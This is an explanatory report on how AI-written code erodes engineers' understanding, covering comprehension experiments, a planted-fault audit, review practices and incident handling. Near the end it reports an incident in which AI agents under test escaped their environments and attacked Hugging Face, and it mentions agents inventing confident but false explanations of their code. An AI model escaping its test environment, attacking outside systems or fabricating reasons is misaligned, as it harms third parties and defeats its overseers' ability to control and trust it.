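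On these figures, people who had prompted an AI tool and fitted its output together understood the result nearly as well as their own work, and much better than a stranger's. The size of the gap between self-written and AI-assisted code is uncertain, since the data are compatible with AI-assisted code taking from about 1% to about 60% longer per fault. Using the tool saved participants ten minutes of programming time and added only 30 seconds to their total search for faults, but they missed more faults.

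However, the conditions favoured a small gap. Each program was a single function, short enough to hold in mind at once. The chat tool ran on a model with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, with its reasoning mode switched off, and it never got the grading task right at the first attempt. Several participants believed that correcting its errors had taught them where to look. Users of a stronger model would have less to correct, so they might learn less, though the code might also be closer to what they expected. Someone who lets an agent write thousands of lines and approves them after a glance may understand the code more as a stranger would.

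The participants also searched for the faults in the same session as they wrote the code. They said they had remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in self-written code and 34% of those in AI-assisted code. The test therefore measures memory as well as reasoning. Because memory fades, an engineer who finds every fault the day after writing the code may do much worse months later.

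### Extending the code

After the quiz, Balepur and colleagues gave the students 20 minutes to extend their games by colouring the symbols, adding a reset button and letting players win by taking all four corners. Both groups now had only the restricted chatbot, so nobody could have an agent write the code.

The former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment shows no clear difference. Two opposing effects seem to have nearly cancelled out. The agent users started from games that met more of the original requirements, which raised their extension scores by an estimated 18 points, but they understood their games less well, which lowered their scores by an estimated 20 points. The remaining 6 points in their favour are too uncertain to interpret.

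The result reverses when the researchers control for initial accuracy. Among students whose first games were equally good, those who used the agent did worse at extending them. The agent users' overall score had held up because the agent gave them a better starting point, not because they knew how to build on it.

Some of the reversal in the adjusted result may come from differences between the students. In the chatbot group, the more skilled students built the better games, whereas in the agent group nearly everyone built a good one. A chatbot user with an excellent game was therefore probably a strong programmer, while an agent user with an equally good game might not have been. The researchers adjusted for skill with a 12-question quiz, but a quiz that short can't measure all of it. The unadjusted result also matters to an operator, because an operator gets the better starting point together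 with the weaker understanding.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*. They asked 21 students to add a registration feature to an online shop's code, which had more than 200 files. Eleven of the students could use ChatGPT. All 21 then drew a diagram of the system and answered multiple-choice questions about it, with an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing. Finally, they had to add a similar login feature without AI or the internet.

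The two groups understood the system about equally well, scoring 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without. Only three people finished the login feature, and one of them had used AI for the first task. Alakmeh and colleagues also sorted the participants by how much they relied on AI. Eight people let the AI lead, or were lost without it. Four of the five in this group who had ChatGPT finished the first task, but none of the eight finished the second, and their average comprehension score was 0.36. The others averaged about 0.75. Part of this gap comes from the sorting itself, because the researchers had used the diagrams and other results to assign people to groups.

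The ten people in the middle group drew good diagrams, answered the questions well and averaged 0.76, slightly more than the three most self-reliant participants. But none of the ten completed the login feature, mostly because they weren't fluent enough in the technologies involved. If the shop tests its engineers only by asking them to explain the refund module, it may pass people who can't repair it.

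### Where AI makes up for partial understanding

The shop's engineers will normally have AI tools when something breaks, so a test without them may be too strict. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, gave ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, up to three hours to fix the registration feature in an unfamiliar program of 35,000 lines. Three of the five students with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

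The researchers rated each person's understanding afterwards as high, medium or low. Both people with high understanding succeeded and both with low understanding failed, and one person in each pair had ChatGPT. Among those with medium understanding, two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded and none of the three without it did. This fits the view that AI can make up for some of what an engineer doesn't know, as long as she knows enough to direct it.

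With three people on each side, the pattern could easily be due to chance. The team and the task also overlap heavily with those of Alakmeh and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. Because the ratings came after the task, nobody can tell how much each person understood at the start.

In the recordings, one participant misread ChatGPT's advice and changed the wrong function, but ChatGPT kept to its original diagnosis through several exchanges until the participant saw the mistake. Another participant pasted in a piece of code, and ChatGPT misidentified which part of the system it belonged to. The participant followed its advice, then spent an hour looking for the error this had caused. Asking ChatGPT more questions didn't help, because they were all based on the same false picture of the program. An audit should therefore include a case in which the AI's diagnosis is wrong,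 to see whether the engineer notices.

### When new developers take over

Borg and colleagues' *Echoes of AI* (2025) is the most reassuring evidence for operators that rely on AI, and it is a larger experiment than the others. According to Alenezi, 151 people took part, 95% of them professional developers, and AI assistance cut the median time to build a feature by 30.7%. New developers then took over the code and developed it further. In this second stage, a preregistered randomised trial, Borg and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for those who inherited AI-assisted code.

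The findings of Borg and colleagues don't contradict the comprehension experiments. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for a newcomer to work with, while the comprehension experiments tested what the code's own author knows about it. A newcomer has no memory of writing the code, whether or not its author used AI, so she will do equally well with both kinds if they are equally readable.

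In the planted-fault experiment, strangers to the code took more than twice as long per fault as the people who had written it. An operator can lose that head start even if the code stays just as good. If the refund module fails tonight, the shop needs someone who already knows the code. If the repair can wait a week, a competent newcomer can read the module first, and the trial suggests that AI assistance will not have made her job harder. The trial therefore suggests that an operator can reduce its cognitive debt when the code is readable, but it doesn't measure how much of that debt the operator has.

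### Asking people how well they understand

The easiest test is to ask people how well they understand the component. Oertel and colleagues had participants rate their understanding of each program from 1 to 5 before searching it for faults. For each extra point, participants needed about 20% less time per fault. Self-ratings by Balepur's students accounted for about a third of the variation in their quiz scores. In the study by Alakmeh and colleagues, the people who relied most on AI were also the least confident that they could make a similar change again, at 1.9 out of 5.

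But the ratings were a poor guide to the difference between the two kinds of code. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same score to their self-written and AI-assisted programs, 12 rated the self-written program higher, and 3 rated it lower. This is probably because nearly everyone gave high ratings, which left little room to show a gap. All 33 rated their understanding of their own code at 4 or 5, and 27 did the same for the AI-assisted code.

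When the interviewer later revealed what the study was about, every participant agreed that in general they understood generated code less well than their own. They may have said this to please the interviewer, or they may have known it in general without applying it to the program in front of them. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

The shop can use self-ratings to decide where to look first, since an engineer who says she doesn't understand a module is probably right. It should not accept a high rating as proof, particularly from someone whose job may depend on the rating.

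An operator has to test the individuals it depends on, because a manager can't infer understanding from the fact that someone used AI. In the Copilot study, the eight students with the higher quiz scores each went back about 11 times to look at the code after writing some of it, compared with about twice for the other seven. Stronger programmers may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the better scores, but it does show that people using the same tool on the same task can learn very different amounts. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin also found lower quiz scores among developers who learned a new code library with AI, especially those who had the AI write the code.

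### An audit an operator can run

None of these researchers was designing an audit for companies, and nobody has shown that scoring well on any of their tests leads to faster repairs. But the tests need little equipment, and an operator can combine them as follows.

1. **Choose the components.** Start with those where a serious failure would do most harm, and give priority to any that agents have changed heavily since the last audit. Add one at random from the rest, in case the operator has misjudged which ones matter.
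2. **Match the test to the job.** Write down what staff must be able to do with each component, and test that. The table below gives examples.
3. **Ask two engineers separately.** Give them the same questions, and don't let them confer, because the less certain one will tend to follow the other. Where their answers differ, run the code to see who is right. Check some of the answers on which they agree as well, since they may share a mistake.
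4. **Plant faults in a copy.** Someone who knows the component but isn't taking the test should plant them, on a machine with no connection to the live system. Don't reveal how many there are. Include some that involve the outside world, such as a missing check for duplicate payments, as well as slips within a single line.
5. **Give the same test to a stranger.** A competent engineer who has never seen the component will find some of the faults through general skill. In the experiment, strangers found two-thirds of them. What matters is how far the component's own engineers beat that score.
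6. **Score the results.** Record the faults found, the time taken and the number of correct lines marked as faulty. For open questions, write the marking scheme beforehand and have two people mark each answer independently.
7. **Repeat with new faults.** Do this every few months, after any large change, and whenever one of the engineers leaves.

| Staff must be able to | Test | Example from the refund module |
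|---|---|---|
| Predict it | Describe a case and ask what the component will do | A valid £49 request arrives and the payment provider doesn't reply for ten seconds. What happens next? |
| Change it | Ask for a small change without an agent, and a list of what else it affects | Allow refunds for 45 days over Christmas |
| Repair it | Plant faults in a copy | Find out why this version pays some customers twice |
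| Explain it | Ask for the reasons behind a rule, and compare them with the records | Why is the limit £50? |

Most of the experiments left out the last kind of question, although it is the one customers and regulators are most likely to ask. In an experiment on AI assistants, Scalabrino, Oliveto and colleagues define code ownership as a developer's ability to argue for her implementation choices, which is a good standard for marking the answers. If nobody can give a reason and no record exists, the component has intent debt, and studying the code further won't remove it.

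The operator can use the same faults to check the component's automated tests. A fault the tests catch would probably never reach customers, so it matters less if the engineers miss it. A fault that both the tests and the engineers miss is the most serious result the audit can produce.

Trained models and agents need different tests. For the fraud model, the shop could ask staff to predict which of 20 past requests will get high scores, or feed the model a wrongly formatted field and see whether anyone can work out why its scores have shifted. For the agent with access to payments, the shop could add an unauthorised payment to a copy of the agent's activity record and ask the person who reviews those records to check the copy.

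### How much a score proves

An engineer who finds all four faults in the refund module might still miss half the faults of this kind. If she finds each such fault with probability *p*, her chance of finding all four is *p*⁴, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.47. Her perfect score therefore rules out only values of *p* below about 0.47, at a one-sided 95% confidence level.

If she finds three of the four faults, the score rules out only detection rates below about 25%. Testing her on more faults helps, but slowly. Finding eight out of eight rules out rates below 69%, and she would have to find 29 out of 29 to rule out rates below 90%.

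In the planted-fault experiment, strangers found 66.9% of faults on average and authors found 88.5%. If the shop plants four faults and passes only people who find all of them, a stranger with that average has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and an author with that average has a 39% chance of failing. With 12 faults and a pass mark of 10, the stranger's chance of passing is still about 19%, but the author's chance of failing falls to about 15%. Raising the pass mark to 11 cuts the stranger's chance of passing to about 6% but raises the author's chance of failing to about 41%.

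A small module may not have room for 12 separate faults, and a copy with that many may be too broken to run. The shop can instead plant four at a time in three sessions over a year and add up the results, if neither the engineer nor the module changes much in between. It should also record the time taken per fault. In the experiment, strangers took about twice as long per fault as people who had produced the code with AI, so timing may show a difference that the score on a handful of faults can't.

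These calculations assume that the faults are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with another, but real faults vary in difficulty. If three of the four planted faults are reversed conditions, an engineer who spots one will look for the others, so the test contains fewer than four independent trials. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. An engineer who finds every reversed condition may still not know that the module resends unanswered requests.

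Testing two engineers reduces the risk, but by less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If they were, and each engineer missed 20% of faults, both would miss the same fault only 4% of the time. But engineers who learned about the module from the same out-of-date document may miss the same 20%.

### Ways to game the audit

People can pass an audit without understanding the component. An engineer with access to the shop's code archive can find planted faults in a few seconds by comparing the copy with the original, and an AI tool may find simple slips almost as quickly. The operator should run the audit on a machine without access to the archive or AI tools. To learn how staff would perform with their usual tools, it can also run a second audit with AI and record the two scores separately.

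An engineer can find all the faults by marking every suspicious line, so the score has to count wrong markings. She can also answer many questions from general programming knowledge alone. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by giving some recall questions to two students who had never seen the code, and the students did no better than chance. An operator can likewise give its questions to someone who has never seen the component, and drop any that person gets right.

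A team leader who needs a good result may also rig the audit by planting obvious faults, choosing the best-understood component, or sending the same expert every time. Relying on the same expert can hide the fact that nobody else understands the component. A subtler method is to reclassify a poorly understood component as unimportant so that it is no longer audited. Someone outside the team should choose the components, faults and people, and should review any component whose classification has been lowered.

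How teams respond to the test depends on what the operator does with the scores. If a low score costs someone a bonus, the team will concentrate on raising the score. Engineers have a reason to admit what they don't know if a low score instead gets the team a week to study the module.

Cramming is harder to classify. The researchers hid the coming tests from their participants because people who expect questions study the code more closely, but an operator can keep that secret only once. After the first audit, an engineer may read an AI-written summary of the refund module the evening before the next one. The shop benefits, at least for a while, if she learns how the module works, but if she only memorises the summary, she will probably do well on recall and purpose and badly on planted faults. An unannounced test two months later will show how much she has retained.

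## Keeping understanding while AI writes the code

If an audit shows that nobody understands the refund module, the shop can pay an engineer to study it for a week. It can't do that for every module its agents change, so it also needs ways of working that preserve understanding while the agents write code.

Developers have suggested many ways to keep understanding code that AI writes. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) gathers these suggestions from 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by working programmers. According to the articles, people lose understanding partly because agents produce code faster than anyone can read it, reviewers look at it less closely, nobody records the reasons behind it, and managers push for speed. The articles also propose practices to counter each of these causes.

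In their review, Tavantzis and colleagues collect what people report and leave it to later research to test whether the practices work. They do not say how often each cause or practice came up, because people who write about AI online may be unusually keen on it or hostile to it. Many of the 76 articles also respond to the same blog post by Storey, an author of the review, so they are not independent observations.

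A small survey gives a rough idea of how developers experience the loss. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate their agreement with 26 statements about programming, once for working with AI and once for working without it. With AI, 27 people agreed more strongly with the statement "I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do", 16 gave the same answer, and 5 agreed less. Average agreement was 2.85 out of 5 without AI and 3.73 with it. More than half of the respondents also reported talking through technical problems with colleagues less often when they worked with AI, which gives understanding fewer chances to spread through a team.

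These are volunteers' impressions, partly from memory. When asked whether they could work out why a program was failing, the volunteers gave answers too mixed to show a difference, so people who feel lost may still be able to fix the program.

### Code arrives faster than anyone can read it

Suppose the shop has eight engineers who each spend five hours a week reviewing code at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 8 × 5 × 300 = 12,000 lines a week. If their agents produce 30,000 lines a week, 18,000 go unread. After ten weeks, the shop is running 180,000 lines that nobody has read.

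The reading speed is an assumption. It is a little slower than the 400 lines an hour used for Bun, which is fast. At 400 lines an hour, the engineers would read 16,000 lines a week and still have 140,000 left to read after ten weeks.

The 30,000 lines are also invented, but plausible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. Eight such developers would have gone from changing about 9,700 lines a week, which the shop's engineers could have read, to about 23,000, which would have been too many for them to read.

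Some developers face a wider gap. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents and similar tools, and 18 of them also used agents in their own work. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Agents can also make code longer than necessary. The same interviewee found that an agent had written a new version of something without removing the old one, so readers had to understand both.

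The usual advice is to keep changes small. Some developers have a rule never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. That can mean splitting the work or generating less of it. Splitting a 3,000-line change into ten pieces may make it easier to follow, because each piece has one purpose, and it lets the team undo one piece without undoing the others. But the engineers still have 3,000 lines to read. Only a limit on the total would keep the code within what they can review, and for the shop that would mean giving up 60% of what its agents could produce.

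Reviewers can fall behind even when each change is small if there are too many changes, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Its developers submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the shared code. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but even 61 lines would take only about 12 minutes to read at the shop's reading speed.

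### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early-2025 baseline of 21.2. The researchers also compared each developer before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their more cautious estimate from this comparison is a 1.46-fold gain.

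The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
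| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read everything as closely as before, though some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that turned up nothing to comment on.

This did not lead to a visible wave of failures. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that developers accept, as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, once the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were.

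The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If thinner review had let through many obviously broken changes, developers would have reverted a larger share of them. But the number of reverts still grew because the total number of pull requests did. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

Also, a team can revert a faulty change only after it has noticed the fault and traced it to that change. If nobody understands the code well enough to do this, the fault remains and the revert rate stays low. Even when developers find a fault, they may write a new fix instead of reverting the change. And the company's output grew mainly in newer repositories, where much of the code had not yet had time to cause problems.

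The merge rate is even less informative, because it depends on how strict reviewers are. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The figures also don't show whether anyone at the company could explain a typical change from the previous autumn.

### Making someone explain the change

A comprehension gate is a rule that a change may not ship until a person has shown they can explain it. Some developers want the author to describe the normal case, how the change could fail, and why this approach was better than the alternatives. Others set up the agent to quiz them and block the change until they answer properly. Tavantzis and colleagues advise teams to treat a poor explanation as a gap to close before merging rather than a reason to reject the change.

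Comprehension gates have better evidence than the other practices because they have been tested in an experiment. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports on 78 beginners, 53 of them undergraduates and 25 recent graduates of a coding bootcamp. They knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned them to three groups of 26.

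In the first phase, everyone had 90 minutes to build a web application in which students log in, browse courses, enrol, and get a warning if two courses clash. One group worked by hand with the official documentation. Another could freely use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, inside their code editor. The third group had the same model, but the editor blocked each sizeable piece of generated code until the participant explained in writing why it worked and how it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the application holds.

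A second AI model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation from 1 to 5. To pass with a 3, a participant had to explain how the parts affected each other, not just repeat what the code did. After a failed attempt, the participant received a few guiding questions from the grader and tried again. On average, participants met the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. The median participant spent 14.2 minutes on it in total.

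The second phase began immediately, when Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's application. The original enrolment code waited for the server to confirm the request before showing the course as added. The altered code didn't wait and no longer undid the change if the request failed, so courses appeared on the student's list and vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

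| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups built about equally good applications, but the success rate for repairs was 38 percentage points higher in the group with the gate. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 12 to 59 points, so the gate probably helped these participants, but it's hard to say how much. The comparison with the group that worked by hand is less reliable, because many people in that group had not finished their applications when the second phase began.

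The test also favored the gate, because the question about state updates covered the same logic that the planted fault later broke. Of the gated participants who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. The experiment shows that people who have just explained a piece of logic are better at repairing it minutes later, but not that they would have found a fault in logic the gate's questions hadn't covered, or the same fault six months later. Sankaranarayanan also can't rule out that slowing participants down helped regardless of what they wrote.

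Six people with unrestricted AI repaired the fault without having faced a gate. While building, they had each asked the model to explain its code about four times, whereas those who failed had hardly ever asked. The six may have been stronger programmers to begin with, but the habit of asking for explanations is easy to adopt.

### Would a gate help professionals?

A professional might gain much less from the gate. The participants were learning how React applications handle slow server replies while they built one, so the gate may mostly have taught them that. An experienced React developer already knows why the code has to wait, and could well have spotted the missing wait unaided. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the gate may be only a burden for experts. Research on teaching has also found that guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the subject.

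But an engineer can't learn from general experience what is peculiar to one system, such as the finance report that depends on the refund window. In Oertel and colleagues' planted-fault experiment, people new to the code were much slower than the people who had written it. The developers Shen and Tamkin tested were not beginners, yet they learned less about a new library when they used AI.

So a gate for professionals, like the audit's prediction questions, should test understanding of the system around the code. "What does this function do?" is a poor question because an engineer can answer it just by reading the function.

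A gate may also become less effective with repeated use. The participants attended one two-hour session and had no customer deadline. An engineer who faces the gate 30 times a week for a year will learn what kind of answer passes. Even in the experiment, one participant passed with circular explanations and then failed to repair the fault.

The shop can test this itself by requiring explanations for half of its components, chosen at random, and then running the audit with planted faults on both halves after three months. With a dozen components the result would be rough, but it would apply to the shop's own engineers and code.

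### Rotating the reviewers

A gate only ensures that one person understands a change, but code review can spread that understanding to a second. Tavantzis and colleagues collected sources in which developers suggest rotating reviewers, or rotating responsibility for whole components, so that everyone can describe the most critical parts.

In the shop, the engineer who knows that the refund module resends unanswered requests would hand over reviews of that module to a colleague for a month and answer the colleague's questions. The colleague would read more slowly and miss more at first. Both engineers could review risky changes, with the colleague going first so that the colleague can't just agree with the expert.

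Rotation spreads knowledge only if reviewers discuss the reasoning. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanations, so human review was often already a poor way to learn. AI may also reduce how much human review happens. In Mali and colleagues' survey, 18 of 48 respondents said they reviewed colleagues' pull requests less when working with AI, and none said they did so more.

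The case for rotating reviewers still rests on experience and common sense. Nobody in the review reports comparing a team that rotates them with one that doesn't.

### Writing down the reasons

The refund module's code doesn't show why its limit is £50. Developers write down such reasons in decision records, which are short notes kept with the code. They cover what a change is for, which alternatives the team rejected, and what has to stay true for the choice to make sense. A useful record for the limit might be: "£50 because fraud above that amount cost more than checking by hand. Look at this again if either cost changes."

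People have always neglected these notes, but a team could often make up for it by asking around. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that when he didn't understand why code was written a certain way, he asked the developer who wrote it, but a model can't. When an agent wrote the code, the humans may have nobody to ask either, because whatever the agent considered was in a session that has ended.

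Records can help agents as well as people. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 people who build such agents, and about 84% rated it effective to write recurring project knowledge into instructions that agents can reuse. Almost as many approved of having an agent stop and ask a person when it lacks information it needs. These are the opinions of people who build the tools, and they concern how well the agents work, not how well the staff understand the result.

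Some companies keep much more than short notes. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two meetings of researchers and engineers in Singapore and New York, where people from industry described keeping specifications, prompts and logs of the agents' steps alongside the code. These records make it possible to reconstruct what an agent did, but they can also make the one sentence that matters hard to find. A saved prompt that reads "pay refunds under £50 automatically" records the limit but not the reason for it, and nobody has time to read a log of several thousand steps.

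The person who made the decision should therefore write the record the same day, in a few lines. If an agent picked a value and no person considered it, the record should include a note such as "The agent chose a ten-second timeout. Nobody has checked whether it is right." The next engineer then knows that the value might be wrong and that she can change it without overturning somebody's careful decision.

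### Deciding in advance what not to delegate

Unlike Storey's students, many of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed noticed that they were losing their understanding of their projects. One said the AI-generated code contained a landmine that might eventually explode, but that he had no choice except to keep moving. Another said he had let code run because it worked, and when he later wanted to restructure it, he had no way to begin.

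A team in this position needs permission to go slower. More audits won't help, because the team already knows what it doesn't understand. The mandate that He and colleagues studied counted merged pull requests but not how well they were reviewed, so a developer who spent an afternoon reading a colleague's code gained nothing by that measure. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and deciding beforehand which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

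An operator can also decide beforehand what agents may do. Developers in Tavantzis and colleagues' sources say people should keep firm control of logins, payments, data deletion and changes to a database's structure, but are happy to let agents write routine code, tests and prototypes. As a middle option, an engineer can define what each function must accept and return and let the agent fill in the rest, or write the code herself while the agent makes suggestions.

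It helps to make these rules before a deadline is close. Accepting the agent's code takes a second and understanding it takes an hour, and an engineer who asks for that hour the evening before a release usually won't get it. Being able to point to an existing rule, such as one about payment code, gives the engineer a better chance.

Some teams take the opposite course and let AI maintain what AI wrote. They hand each bug to an agent, ask for a fix, and run the tests again. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 53.9% of respondents called this effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices covered. A more ambitious practice, which 67.1% rated effective, is to keep specifications and tests good enough that an agent can rewrite the component from scratch whenever necessary. The port of Bun shows that something like this can work when the tests are very strong. The shop's refund module has poor tests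 for provider failures, so a new version could easily bring back the double refunds.

### What each practice changes in the sum

The shop's engineers can read 12,000 of the 30,000 lines that arrive each week. The table shows how each practice, adopted alone, would change those figures. All the assumptions are invented.

| Practice | Assumption | Lines read per week | Unread lines running after ten weeks |
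|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12,000 | 180,000 |
| Split changes into smaller ones | Reading speeds up to 350 lines an hour | 14,000 | 160,000 |
| Limit output to what people can read | Agents produce 12,000 lines | 12,000 | 0 |
| Comprehension gate | Each 300 lines take an hour to read and 10 minutes to explain | About 10,300 | 0, but about 197,000 are waiting to ship |
| Rotate reviewers | Newcomers slow reading to 240 lines an hour | 9,600 | 204,000 |
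| Write decision records | Each engineer gives up half an hour of reading | 10,800 | 192,000 |
| Limit delegation in critical components | Agents write 12,000 lines there and 18,000 elsewhere | 12,000, all critical | 180,000, none critical |

Only the practices that hold the agents back reduce the number of unread lines in service to zero. A gate does this by keeping code out of service until someone has read it. If the agents keep working at full speed, the queue grows by almost 20,000 lines a week, and sooner or later someone will propose switching off the gate. The shop would do better to slow the agents from the start. The only other way to read everything is to spend more time reading, and 30,000 lines a week would take each engineer 12.5 hours.

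Rotation and decision records are worth having, even though they take time away from reading and so increase the number of unread lines. A manager who judged the team by that number alone would abolish both, but rotation protects the team when an engineer leaves, and decision records preserve reasons that engineers could not recover by reading the code.

Limiting delegation still leaves the shop with 180,000 unread lines, but they are in components like the sales reporting tool, where a mistake produces a wrong chart. For most operators this is probably the best trade-off in the table, provided they have sorted their components honestly. The shop could also add a gate for the critical components only, but the explanations would reduce the amount it can read to about 10,300 lines a week, so the agents' share of the critical work would have to shrink to match.

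The sum weights every line equally and counts a line as understood once somebody has read it. Teams delete or replace a lot of code within months, so some of the backlog disappears without anyone reading it. But an engineer who read something in March may remember little of it by September.

### How the practices fail

All of these practices can become formalities, most easily when people approve changes without reading them. The shop can catch the most obvious cases by comparing the size of each change with the time the reviewer spent on it. At 300 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes nearly seven hours to read, so someone who approves it after four minutes can't have read it properly. Reviewers who know about this check can get around it by leaving the page open. Answers to questions are harder to fake, so the shop could also pick two approved changes a week and ask each reviewer what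 would break if the team removed a particular part.

As with the audit, a poor answer should lead to help, not punishment. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend measuring comprehension for the team as a whole and keeping scores out of individual appraisals.

Asking the agent to explain its own code is often a sensible way to start, but the engineer may then paste the answer into the pull request, the decision record and the comprehension gate, and an AI reviewer may approve all three. The shop then has complete documentation for a change that no person has thought about. One developer in the review warns that an agent asked for a reason may invent one that sounds confident. A wrong explanation leaves the shop worse off than none, because the next engineer will trust it.

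The shop can require a person to check at least one claim in every AI-written explanation by running the code. If the claim is that the module never sends the same refund twice, someone can block the payment provider's reply in a test and see whether a second refund goes out. Until someone has done such a check, the explanation should be labeled as unverified. For critical changes, a colleague can also ask the person responsible to explain the change face to face, with the screen off.

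The practices can also leave only one person understanding the code. If a team requires at least one engineer to understand each change, it will send every difficult change to whoever understands it fastest. She improves with each one while the others fall further behind, and soon she is the only one who can explain the payment code. Developers in the review describe this happening with small groups who end up handling all the security work and all the hardest parts of a system. A rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes, like the one Amazon reportedly introduced, could have the same effect if the same few people do all the approving.

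Suppose each engineer has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. If only one understands the payment code, the company has a 15% chance of losing that understanding that year. If two do, and they decide independently, the chance that both leave is about 2%. The real figure is higher because colleagues often leave together, for instance after a bad reorganisation, but a second person still removes most of the risk.

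The shop can test whether a second person understands the payment code by sending the expert on holiday for two weeks. During that time, a colleague handles every change to the code and writes down each question they would have asked the expert. When the expert returns, the two go through the list together and add the answers to the decision records.

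## Handling an incident in a component nobody can explain

An incident is an unplanned failure or harmful action by a running system that needs a response. Suppose the shop's refund module starts paying customers twice at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the engineer on call has never worked on it. Someone has to notice the problem, contain the damage, restore the service, diagnose the cause, repair the fault and learn from what happened. The engineer can do some of this without knowing anything about the module's code, and she may well restore the service before anyone knows what went wrong.

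### Noticing the failure

Double refunds are harder to spot than a website outage, because every payment goes through and the module reports no error. The shop could catch many of them with an alarm that goes off whenever the refunds on an order add up to more than the customer paid. Whoever sets the alarm needs to know what the module should never do, but not how it works inside.

Staff also have to act on early warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so,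 OpenAI already knew how to detect such behaviour but wasn't using that knowledge in its tests.

### Finding out whose system is responsible

An operator can know about an attack or failure without knowing that its own system caused it. AI agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI made the connection when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

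Working out what the agents had done took much longer. OpenAI published its report on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI had worked with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR and Redwood had to reconstruct which agents took part, how they worked together and what they were trying to achieve. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

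Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, so their 91-page analysis doesn't include an independent check of how OpenAI handled the earlier warning signs, or of why it needed another week to recognise its own agents.

Knowing how a model works inside would have helped little in tracing the attack. An operator needs a record that connects each outside action to the agent that took it, and someone to compare that record with reports of trouble elsewhere. The shop can keep such a record for payments by labeling each one with the component and version that sent it.

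### Containing the damage

The engineer's next job is to stop the double payments, even if she can't yet explain them. If the shop has built a switch that turns off automatic refunds and sends every request to a person, she can use it at once. Customers will wait longer, but the shop will stop losing money.

The engineer on call needs to know where the module's off switch is, what else will stop when she uses it, and whether she may use it without waking a manager. She also needs to know what not to do, such as restarting the module while requests to the payment provider are still unanswered. Someone who understands the module can write all of this on one page months earlier, so that she doesn't have to understand the module herself.

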